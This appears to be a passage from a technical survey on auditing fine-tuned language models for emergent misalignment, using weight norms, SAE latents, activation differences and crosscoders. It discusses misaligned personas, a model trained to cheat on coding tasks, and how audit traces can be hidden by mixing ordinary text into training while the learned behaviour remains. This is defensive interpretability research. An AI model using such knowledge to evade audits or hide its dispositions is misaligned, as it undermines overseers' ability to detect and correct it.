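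This result partly supports using size as a guide. The vector is the average change in activations at a layer, so the most consistent part of the change from fine-tuning was enough to cause the harmful behaviour. However, the tests measured compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to a loss of refusal than to unprompted malice. Cao and colleagues also found that misalignment stayed limited until the steering reached a critical strength, then rose quickly. Doubling the size of a change therefore doesn't necessarily double its effect, even along one direction.

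### Updates of similar norm

A direct test of norm would compare updates with the same norm and see whether they change behaviour equally. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) came close to this in *Not How Many, But Which*, though they tested mathematical skill rather than malice. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that are better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They let training change only 10,000 of an adapter's roughly 20 million parameters.

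When they chose those numbers at random, accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose only from 9.5% to 9.8%. When they chose those whose gradients most consistently pointed the same way, accuracy reached 64.2%, slightly above the full adapter's 62.8%. On a related maths dataset, they tracked how the model's predicted tokens changed as the weights moved. The random subsets reached a similar norm but left the predictions almost unchanged.

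The result depended on the kind of training. Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, random and chosen subsets performed about equally well. Averaged over seven instruction-following tests, the same small model scored 53.0% before training, 61.6% with a random subset and 62.1% with the best chosen one. Sehanobish and Lovering explain that supervised gradients point in similar directions from step to step, so most subsets accumulate a useful change. Under GRPO, they say, successive gradients are nearly perpendicular and mostly cancel. The emergently misaligned models of Soligo and colleagues came from supervised fine-tuning, so the GRPO result may overstate how poorly norm would work as a guide for those models.

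### Narrow and general solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also compared the norms of a broadly misaligned model and a narrowly misaligned one. Ordinary training on bad medical advice produced a *general* solution, a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of unrelated ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields failed to produce a narrow solution, because either the misalignment remained broad or the model learned little bad advice of any kind.

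They therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised the tuned model for differing from the chat model, measured by KL divergence, on advice outside medicine. This produced a *narrow* solution, which gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They trained both solutions as a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24.

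They compared efficiency by scaling each finished update to a range of norms and measuring the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solutions achieved. They compared stability by replacing each update **x** with √(1−ε²)**x** + ε**y**, where **y** is random noise perpendicular to **x** and ε sets the amount of noise. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster at every noise level. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions turned into general ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues also concluded that the general solution is much easier to achieve than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

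The general solution had a smaller norm than the narrow one but about twice the KL divergence from the chat model. The penalty was designed to create this gap in divergence on non-medical questions, but the gap also appeared on medical questions, which the penalty did not cover. An auditor ranking the two models by weight norm would thus put the narrowly misaligned one first, even though the broadly misaligned one's outputs changed more.

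Ranking directions by size also failed in this experiment. The team tracked how the steering vectors changed during training and found that three principal components (the directions along which the vectors varied most) accounted for 79% of the variance, but these three could not reproduce the misaligned behaviour. The remaining 21% may contain something essential, although shortening a vector could also put it below the kind of threshold that Cao and colleagues describe.

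With a weaker penalty, some models appeared to have no general misalignment until the team scaled up the whole update. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. With stronger penalties, scaling up did not have this effect. An auditor with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can run the same test with little compute by scaling up the difference and checking how the model behaves.

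### What the comparison implies for rankings by size

These results suggest how ranking changes by size could do worse than chance at identifying the behaviourally important ones, which is the strongest claim against using size. Bringing out a disposition that the model already represents well may take a smaller update than teaching it a narrow exception. If training favours smaller updates, changes to broad dispositions would tend to be small.

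However, the experimenters got the narrow solution only by forcing it with a penalty. Its norm may be larger simply because the model had to learn to behave badly in medicine and normally everywhere else. Ordinary training does not appear to produce narrow solutions for auditors to compare. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, and no run was clearly better aligned than another at a similar or lower training loss.

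The experiment also compares two whole updates in two different models, whereas an auditor has a single model and wants to know which of its many changes matter. To apply the result to the auditor's case, one would have to show that the misaligned part of an update is smaller than the parts that affect layout or phrasing. The experiment doesn't make that comparison, because both solutions were trained on the same kind of answers. It strongly supports the mildest claim, that size does not determine importance. It gives a plausible reason for the strongest claim but does not test it directly.

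### Looking for dispositions in the weights

Auditors can also split a weight change into pieces and sort them by size. Any change ΔW to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ and so on. The *singular values* σ are the sizes of the pieces, largest first, and each **u** is the direction of that piece's output. A rank-one adapter has only one piece, so this method finds its output direction however small the adapter is relative to the model.

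*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring fine-tuned models this way. Its central claim is that the largest pieces encode the key capabilities that fine-tuning introduced. The method records the normal range of activation along each piece's directions while the model runs. The paper also cites an earlier finding that safety fine-tuning changed activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference. If this holds for dispositions generally, ranking the pieces of a weight change by size should work well for auditors.

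Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a case where the weights were less informative. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activation defined a small *subspace*, a set of a few directions and their combinations. Projecting this subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

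Nadaf then looked for the same subspace in the weight changes of published misaligned models, where it accounted for only 0.3% of the change by norm. This small component did not appear to be decisive. Subtracting it from the weights did not selectively reduce the broad misalignment, and blocking weight updates along the subspace during training left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without blocking.

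Nadaf's explanation is that the directions that matter in the activations are the wrong ones to look for in the weights. The edited weight directions overlapped with the true misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. The fine-tunes concentrated their changes about a hundredfold in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf has not tried removing after training. The 0.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the weight change that causes misalignment. The activation results are also limited, because they come from one model and the projection that prevented broad misalignment also wiped out the bad advice the model was being trained to give.

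### Whether misalignment has one direction

If every misaligned model used the same direction, auditors could check that direction in each new model, however little the model had changed, and would hardly need a ranking. The transfer from the medical model to the extreme-sports model suggests this might work, as do two later studies of the same kinds of data.

Nadaf compared the activation shifts in three published models trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. After Nadaf removed what the shifts shared with fine-tuning in general, their similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Haseeb and Tahir trained three models from Qwen2.5-3B on the same subjects and ranked 368 attention heads by how much they moved the activations towards each model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the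 output of each model's own top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect.

A few components can thus account for much of a disposition. But Haseeb and Tahir chose the heads by their contribution to the misalignment direction, so the result doesn't show how those heads would rank by weight change. The generation test also used only nine prompts.

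The evidence for a shared direction is weaker when the training data is more varied. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues trained Olmo-3.1-32B, another open model, on several datasets. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%.

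Format explains some of this difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, and in a Qwen model the direction from the rewritten data had a cosine of 0.46 with the direction from the original data. A mean-difference direction may therefore reflect the format of the training data as well as the misalignment, which would lower the cosine between two models even if they shared a harmful component. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low cosines at every layer between misalignment directions from different subjects.

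In a late draft on six fine-tunes of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Hunter argues that misalignment comes in several independent kinds. The models' directions fell into three groups: medical advice, financial and sports advice, and a profane or malicious style. The average medical and stylistic directions were 100.2 degrees apart, slightly more than perpendicular. Hunter puts medical and financial advice in separate groups, though Li and colleagues found them to be close. The draft is inconsistent, describing a dominant shared component in one place and rejecting a shared core in another.

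Hunter's steering results suggest that the angle between two directions is a poor test of whether they have the same effect. The profane and malicious directions were 57–64% effective in the advice models, despite being almost perpendicular to the medical directions. The reverse transfer was only 12–15% effective. As with the rank-one adapter, vectors that look unrelated can have related effects.

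The disagreement also depends on what counts as the same misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently. A direction that lowers the overall rate might leave one of these behaviours unchanged.

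The evidence so far supports the view that models trained on bad advice in a similar style largely share a direction, at least in the Qwen family, but not that this direction is universal. An auditor who checks a known direction may catch a familiar kind of misalignment, but can't rule out other kinds if the check finds nothing.

### Misalignment as ordinary generalisation

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data, and that talk of a universal direction or an evil persona makes it seem more mysterious than it is. If they are right, researchers should be able to predict before training which prompts will bring out bad behaviour.

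Li and colleagues took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. In the original model, they measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate its answers for evilness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data got answers rated more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning. They reported the best layer for each model, which somewhat inflates the correlation, but the pattern also held across many other layers.

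Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice also sharply reduced misalignment. Telling a model to be evil in its prompt did not produce a consistent relationship with distance. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to a general evil persona.

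This argument is stronger against a uniform persona than against any shared mechanism. A model could have one direction for misalignment and use it more strongly on prompts that resemble its training data. Nadaf's results fit this, since removing a subspace derived from persona prompts prevented misalignment from forming. The two accounts differ mainly on how far the behaviour spreads from the training data and whether a direction found in one model should work in another.

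The importance of an update also depends on how close a user's requests are to the training data. The same weight change may badly affect a person seeking advice and barely affect someone whose request is unlike anything in the training set. Even the wording can matter. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, average evilness varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Each model's weights stayed the same, so their norm could not have predicted the difference.

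## Activation difference: where the causal latents stand in the ranking

Activations depend on the text, so auditors can use them to measure what a fine-tune changed on the kind of question that concerns them. The usual measure is the *activation difference*, the rise in a latent's average activation after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents of GPT-4o by this difference and then steered with those at the top. The ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment ranked between 10th and 573rd out of 2.1 million.

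### How the ranking works

The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that exists before chat-tuning. Only 64 of its latents are active at any one token. The search for causal latents then took six steps:

1. They ran the original chat model and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out misbehaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.
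2. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens except the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
3. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code. They then numbered the latents by the size of the increase, so that latent 1 rose the most.
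4. They steered the original model with each of the first 1,000 latents at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer.
5. They took the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each. They scored each latent at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
6. They kept the ten latents with the strongest control over misalignment.

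Averaging over nine models made the ranking consistent, but Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant latents.

In terms of the formula ΔS ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δzᵢ, the ranking selects latents with a large Δzᵢ, and steering at a strength the researchers choose then selects those with a large gᵢ. Neither step measures the product gᵢ Δzᵢ, which attribution estimates.

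### The ranks of the causal latents

The latent for toxic characters, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", ranks 10th. Three latents for sarcasm rank 31st, 55th and 89th, though it is debatable whether sarcasm is a disposition or only a tone. The other six rank 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. They respond to understatement, scathing reviews, first-person narrative and similar kinds of text.

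Training on bad advice also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, reports on the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. The researchers steered misaligned models towards each one to see whether good behaviour returned. The ten that worked best rank 1st, 66th, 75th, 135th, 249th, 278th, 348th, 505th, 860th and 950th by the size of the fall.

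| Latents read from the top of each list | Misalignment latents seen | Re-aligning latents seen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 300 | 7 | 6 |
| 500 | 9 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers searched only among the latents with the largest activation differences. All twenty causal latents therefore lie in the top 0.05% of the dictionary, but this does not show that activation difference is a good guide to behavioural importance.

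The positions within the first 1,000 are more informative. The ten misalignment latents have an average rank of 229, and four of them are in the top 100. If they were scattered at random among the first 1,000, their average rank would be about 500, and about one would be in the top 100. A random draw would give an average as low as 229 about once in a thousand tries. The four in the top 100 are also the four that steer misalignment most strongly. The re-aligning latents have an average rank of 347, and a random draw would give an average that low about once in twenty tries. So size helps predict effect in this experiment, more clearly for the latents that rose than for those that fell.

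The ranking helps much less if the auditor has little time. At five minutes a latent, reading the top 20 takes under two hours and finds the toxic persona, a valuable lead. None of the other 19 is among the final ten misalignment latents, though nine of them rose more in activation than the toxic persona did. Reading far enough to see all ten would take about 48 hours. An auditor who stops at 20 would miss all the sarcasm latents, which control different behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the latent ranked 31st made the model give more factually incorrect answers, while steering with the toxic persona did not.

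### The largest fall

The latent whose activation fell the most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. When OpenAI steered towards it, misalignment dropped below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Steering with any of the other re-aligning latents made answers less coherent.

OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" latent. On web text, it responds most strongly to instructional and explanatory writing. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Steering towards it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while steering away made them whimsical and abstract. Several of the other nine latents respond to advice or to answers in question-and-answer text.

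Auditors usually test a latent's importance by undoing its change in the fine-tuned model or by adding that change to the original model. These tests can give different results for latents whose activation fell. Many of these latents could re-align a misaligned model, but steering the original model away from them did little to misalign it. OpenAI interprets the misaligned persona latents as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it.

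The evidence that the latent protects against misalignment is only suggestive, because a strong push towards explanatory writing might make a misaligned model sound like a careful assistant whatever had caused its misbehaviour. Restoring the latent to exactly its original level would better test whether its fall contributed to the misbehaviour.

### Latents below the cut

The number of causal latents below rank 1,000 is unknown and could be large. The researchers found ten strong latents in the first 1,000, a rate of 1%. If the rate among the remaining 2.1 million were a hundred times lower, there would still be about 210 strong latents there.

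But many of these latents could not have contributed to the misbehaviour on the test prompts. Each token activates 64 latents, so conversations totalling 5,000 tokens could activate at most 320,000 latents in any one model. A latent that is inactive on these prompts both before and after fine-tuning has a difference of zero. Steering with it might still produce malice, and it might matter on other prompts.

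The ranks are weak evidence of what a longer search would find. None of the ten misalignment latents ranks between 574th and 1,000th, so strong ones may be rarer further down the ranking. Two of the ten re-aligning latents rank 860th and 950th, close to the cutoff, so a longer list would probably have included more of them. Steering with a random sample of latents ranked below 1,000th would give a direct estimate with little effort.

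### Replication in open-weight models

Two other teams repeated the search in open-weight models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. They averaged the difference in activations between the tuned and original models, using only the last token before the answer. They then ranked 131,072 latents by the cosine between each latent's direction and this average difference. This measure is related to activation difference but depends only on direction, so a latent can rank highly without having been active.

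Arditi and Chen chose ten latents from the top 200 in each model, using automatic descriptions and the effects of steering to find ones that looked relevant to misalignment. They included latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Ablating the ten at a single layer considerably reduced the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, and the answers stayed coherent. This is better evidence than steering alone that the latents contribute to the behaviour, because ablation only removes what is already active in the misaligned model.

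The ranking was also fairly stable. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random starting points, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared in all three runs. These included all ten of the latents they had chosen in Llama and five of the ten in Qwen, where nine appeared in at least two runs. A low rank for an important latent is therefore unlikely to be just noise between training runs.

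Many of these latents also rose in models tuned on good medical advice, though usually by less, so a rise does not reliably indicate bad training. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggested, with very low confidence, that chat models strongly suppress such latents and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by comparing each bad-advice model with a good-advice model instead of with the original model. Changes from learning about medicine or law should then largely cancel out. They tested Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models, with training data on medicine, law and security.

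Only 7–27% of latents shifted, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. Vetter and colleagues classified by hand the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most tracked the structure of the conversation, the layout of the prompt or particular tokens, and had no apparent connection to alignment. This directly supports the premise that many large changes matter little, even in narrow fine-tunes and after subtracting a harmless control.

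Vetter and colleagues then selected about 30 latents per model by meaning and steered the models with them. About 20% of these latents caused emergent misalignment. One latent in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to requests for an "uncensored" or evil assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while the highest rate from fine-tuning itself was 35%. Across all four models, they found no correlation between a latent's rank by activation shift and how well it steered.

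In three of the models they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The average of each latent's best misalignment rate was far lower for these than for the ones chosen by meaning:

| Model | Chosen by meaning | Random from the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A high rank was therefore far from sufficient for a latent to be causal. An auditor can do much better at finding the causal latents by examining what the latents respond to than by taking them in order.

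The missing correlation is weaker evidence against size than it appears, because every latent in the test came from the top 200 of a dictionary of 131,000 or more, and the researchers had already filtered them by meaning. Size could separate this group well from the rest of the dictionary and still fail to order the latents within it. The GPT-4o results partly fit this explanation, since four of the ten misalignment latents are in the first hundred places, but none is in the second hundred and three are in the third. Activation difference may work as a coarse filter even where small differences in rank mean little.

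Vetter and colleagues also found that how strongly a latent could cause misalignment did not predict how well it could remove it. The latents that most strongly misaligned Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently re-align the misaligned versions. Another latent in Gemma 2, for megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1%. A fine-tuned model may use only some of the latents that could make it malicious.

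### Ranking without the misalignment prompts

An auditor who measures activations on 44 prompts that draw out misbehaviour has an advantage, because choosing those prompts requires knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each model's training data instead.

| Latent | Rank on misalignment prompts | Rank on training data |
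|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four strongest latents stayed in the top 100, which suggests that an auditor could find them without a test for misalignment. But an auditor who read only the top 40 would now see none of the ten. Two latents fell below rank 1,000 and would not have reached the steering stage.

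The auditor would also have to recognise the latents by what they respond to. Wang and colleagues used the misalignment prompts to establish which latents were causal, and they say they do not know how well that step would work without those prompts. The auditor would probably notice a latent for toxic speech but might overlook one for understatement.

Once an auditor knows which latent to watch, its activation can be a warning sign before behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared in their test when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5% incorrect answers, when measured misalignment was still 0%. It also rose in the GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tasks, another case that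 the test missed.

The researchers had already identified the latent in which they measured these rises. The rises show that a change too slight to register in a behavioural test can still be detected inside the model. They do not establish where the latent would rank in a fresh analysis of a model fine-tuned on 5% bad data, and an auditor who did not already know about the toxic persona would depend on that rank to find it.

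Monitoring known latents can also miss misalignment. When Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the models gave misaligned answers that were often close to incoherent, but the toxic persona latent's activation hardly rose. For the model that cheated on coding tasks, they re-ranked the latents using tests of deception, sabotage and invented facts. They found different causal latents among the top 100, including one that responded to characters lying and another that responded to descriptions of crimes. The ranking therefore depends on which behaviour the prompts elicit.

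### What unrelated text reveals

For some narrow fine-tunes, the average change in activations is so consistent that it is visible even on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The models had been fine-tuned on false facts, bad advice, a word-guessing game or, in one case, lists of numbers that gave the model a preference for cats.

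The method does not need a dictionary of latents. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences at each position. They then inserted the resulting vectors into another prompt to see which tokens the model associated with them. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the models, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the training.

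Steering with the same vectors made the effect more obvious. When the researchers steered the financial model with the average difference and asked it for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to promote high-risk investments.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but could not see the activation results did so in 39%.

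This is good evidence that the size of a change indicates the subject of a narrow fine-tune, but weaker evidence that it indicates the model's disposition. For the models trained on bad advice, the agent could pass the threshold by naming the subject, such as medicine, or by noticing that the advice was bad. A higher grade also required it to recognise the general misalignment. It did so for the financial model shown as an example, but an auditor who stopped at "trained on medical text" would be falsely reassured.

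The researchers also tested whether the average difference affected the models' predictions. In three models trained on false facts, they replaced the component along this direction with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, became better at predicting ordinary web text. Minder and colleagues conclude that the change is a form of overfitting, because a model whose training documents all have the same subject can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time.

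The researchers weakened the trace by adding varying amounts of ordinary web text to a fixed set of 40,000 training documents containing false facts. One ordinary document for every ten false ones was enough to reduce the trace substantially. With equal numbers, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. With two ordinary documents for every false one, text steered with the average difference resembled the training data about as little as text from the unsteered models did.

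The models' belief in the false facts also weakened, but by different amounts. In the Llama model, the trace dropped to the baseline with the smallest addition of ordinary text, and belief fell noticeably. In the Qwen and Gemma models, belief fell considerably less. Mixing in a little ordinary text can therefore prevent this method from identifying the subject of the training while leaving much of the learned behaviour in place. A developer might do this innocently, since it is also a standard way to keep a model from forgetting old skills.

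### Narrow and broad fine-tunes

Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward. The training data was narrow, which they expected to make the misaligned representations stand out. The misbehaviour was also easy to reproduce, and they had only a brief period of training to examine.

One of their experiments suggests why narrow training data gives the toxic persona latent a high rank. They steered the original GPT-4o towards this persona and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell on all the sets of incorrect advice, meaning the model predicted them better, and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Training only on bad advice therefore strongly increases this latent, which also causes the broad misbehaviour.

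Chat-tuning offers no such guarantee. Suppose one example in fifty rewards the model for deferring to a user who is wrong, while nearly every example rewards the layout of a helpful answer. Training would push the layout latents up at almost every step and the deference latent only occasionally. The deference latent could rise much less on average, even if the deference mattered more. The toxic persona latent rose when only 5% of the data was bad, so a minority of examples can still produce a visible change. But the other 95% of that data was correct advice or secure code, which is far more uniform than a chat dataset.

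Evidence from unrelated text supports this distinction. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models and found almost no readable trace of chat-tuning. The one exception was a position in a small Qwen model where seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", counted as relevant. Three models that other developers had tuned on images of food, medicine or the Earth from above fell in between, with faint traces, but an agent that saw the activation results still did better than one that could only question the models.

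The chat-tuning result is partly due to the test's limits. The researchers did not have the real training data, so they used a public chat dataset instead, and "chat" is a much vaguer subject to recognise than cake baking. Even so, a method for identifying the subject of a narrow fine-tune is of little use when the training has no single subject.

Minder and colleagues compared base models with chat models that had later been trained on false facts, so the difference included both chat-tuning and the narrow training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as it did when the comparison excluded chat-tuning. An auditor who has only the base model to compare against may therefore still detect narrow training added at the end. A disposition the model picked up during chat-tuning would be harder to detect.

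Long and varied training creates another difficulty for this ranking, which uses one dictionary to describe both models. If fine-tuning changes the model's representations enough, an SAE trained on the original model may have no latents for the new ones, so the ranking would leave them out. Wang and colleagues suggest that such cases may call for a crosscoder, which learns its dictionary from both models at once.

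## Decoder-norm ratio: what it detects and what it misses

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced the *crosscoder*. Each latent in its shared dictionary has two direction vectors, one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. If a latent represents a concept learned in fine-tuning, its vector for the original model should have almost no length, because that model doesn't use the latent. The *decoder-norm ratio* compares the lengths of the two vectors. An auditor can use it to sort all the latents in a dictionary without first deciding which misbehaviour to look for.

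How well the decoder-norm ratio works depends on how researchers train the crosscoder. Even a well-trained crosscoder can give a middling score to a concept that the base model already had but the fine-tuned model uses in new situations.

### How the ratio works

To compare the medical model with its original, a researcher runs both on the same text and records their activations at the same layer. From each pair of activations, the crosscoder computes a single activation fⱼ for latent j. It then rebuilds both models' activations (apart from a constant term) from the same list of latents:

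**h**_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ **b**ⱼ and **h**_tuned ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ **t**ⱼ

Because the two models share fⱼ, any difference between them has to show up in the vectors **b**ⱼ and **t**ⱼ. If B and T are the lengths of these vectors, then

ratio = ½ (1 + (T − B) / max(T, B))

When T is the larger, this simplifies to 1 − B/(2T). A latent with T = 2 and B = 0.5 scores 0.875.

In their paper on crosscoders, Minder and colleagues label latents with a decoder-norm ratio from 0.9 to 1 "fine-tuned only", those from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared", and those from 0 to 0.1 "original only", and leave the rest unlabelled. A "fine-tuned only" latent's vector for the original model is at most a fifth as long as its vector for the fine-tuned one.

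The ratio is a relative measure. A latent that barely fires and hardly moves the activations can still score 1.

### Two artefacts of the L1 penalty

The original crosscoder minimises the squared reconstruction error in both models plus an L1 penalty that keeps the number of active latents low. Each latent's penalty is proportional to f(B + T).

Adding the two lengths separately encourages latents to belong to one model. If T is 1 and B is 0.1, shortening B slightly reduces the penalty by as much as it would if B were 1, so the penalty favours shortening B until it reaches zero. With the joint length √(B² + T²), the reduction would be about a tenth as large. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joint length gives a more efficient reconstruction, but they chose the sum because they wanted latents specific to one model.

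Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look new.

In **Complete Shrinkage**, the penalty can reduce B to zero when a concept is present in the original model but weaker than in the fine-tuned one. Suppose a concept contributes 0.5 to the original model's activations and 1 to the fine-tuned model's, and the penalty has a weight of 1. For a true contribution c and a rebuilt contribution x, the cost is (c − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = c − ½. The crosscoder therefore rebuilds 0 in the original model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned one. The latent scores 1, although its true lengths would give 0.75. The concept's missing contribution becomes part of the original model's reconstruction error.

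**Latent Decoupling** happens when the crosscoder represents one concept with two latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models. A single shared latent with B = T = 1 adds 2 units of penalty each time it fires. Two latents, one with only a fine-tuned vector and one with only an original vector, also add 2 units together and rebuild the activations equally well. The training loss therefore does not favour the shared latent, and the auditor may see a concept as new when the original model also has it.

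Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two latents' directions, in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so those pairs do reflect a real change in where the two models use the same concept.

The *BatchTopK* training method avoids most of both problems. It keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text, up to a fixed number, instead of penalizing vector lengths. Representing a shared concept with two latents then uses two of the allowed activations where one would be enough.

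### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues use a method they call *Latent Scaling* to check whether a latent is really new. They find the multiplier β that minimises the squared distance between βf**t** and the original model's activations over many texts, where f is the latent's activation and **t** is its fine-tuned vector. They do the same for the fine-tuned model and divide the first β by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a concept that only the fine-tuned model has, and near 1 for one that both have equally.

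Researchers can also find out which artefact caused a false reading by replacing the activations in this calculation with the original model's reconstruction error or its reconstruction. If the latent helps explain the error, the cause is Complete Shrinkage. If it helps explain the reconstruction, the cause is Latent Decoupling, meaning that other latents already represent the same information.

The test found many false readings in crosscoders with an L1 penalty. The table counts a latent's reading as false if its ratio is at least 0.9 but its Latent Scaling score is above 0.6.

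| Fine-tune | L1: latents at 0.9 or above | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents at 0.9 or above | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The last two rows are narrower fine-tunes, one on genuine medical text and one on reasoning problems. With BatchTopK, no latent in either reached 0.9. An auditor who used 0.9 as a fixed cutoff would conclude that the medical training had added nothing, even though Latent Scaling gave 13 latents in that crosscoder a score below 0.2 and 158 a score below 0.6. In the reasoning model, it found none below 0.2 and only two below 0.4, so that training may have added very little.

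### A causal test on a chat model

Even a genuinely new latent may have little effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether latents with high ratios account for the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. From each crosscoder, which had 73,728 latents, they took the 3,176 with the highest ratios and split them into a top and a bottom half. For each half, they did the following:

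1. They ran the base model on 512 chat conversations and recorded its activations at the middle layer.
2. They added the contributions that the selected latents make in the chat model.
3. They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. They measured the KL divergence between this output and the chat model's normal output.

If the selected latents carry what chat-tuning changed, adding them should bring the output closer to the chat model's and reduce the divergence.

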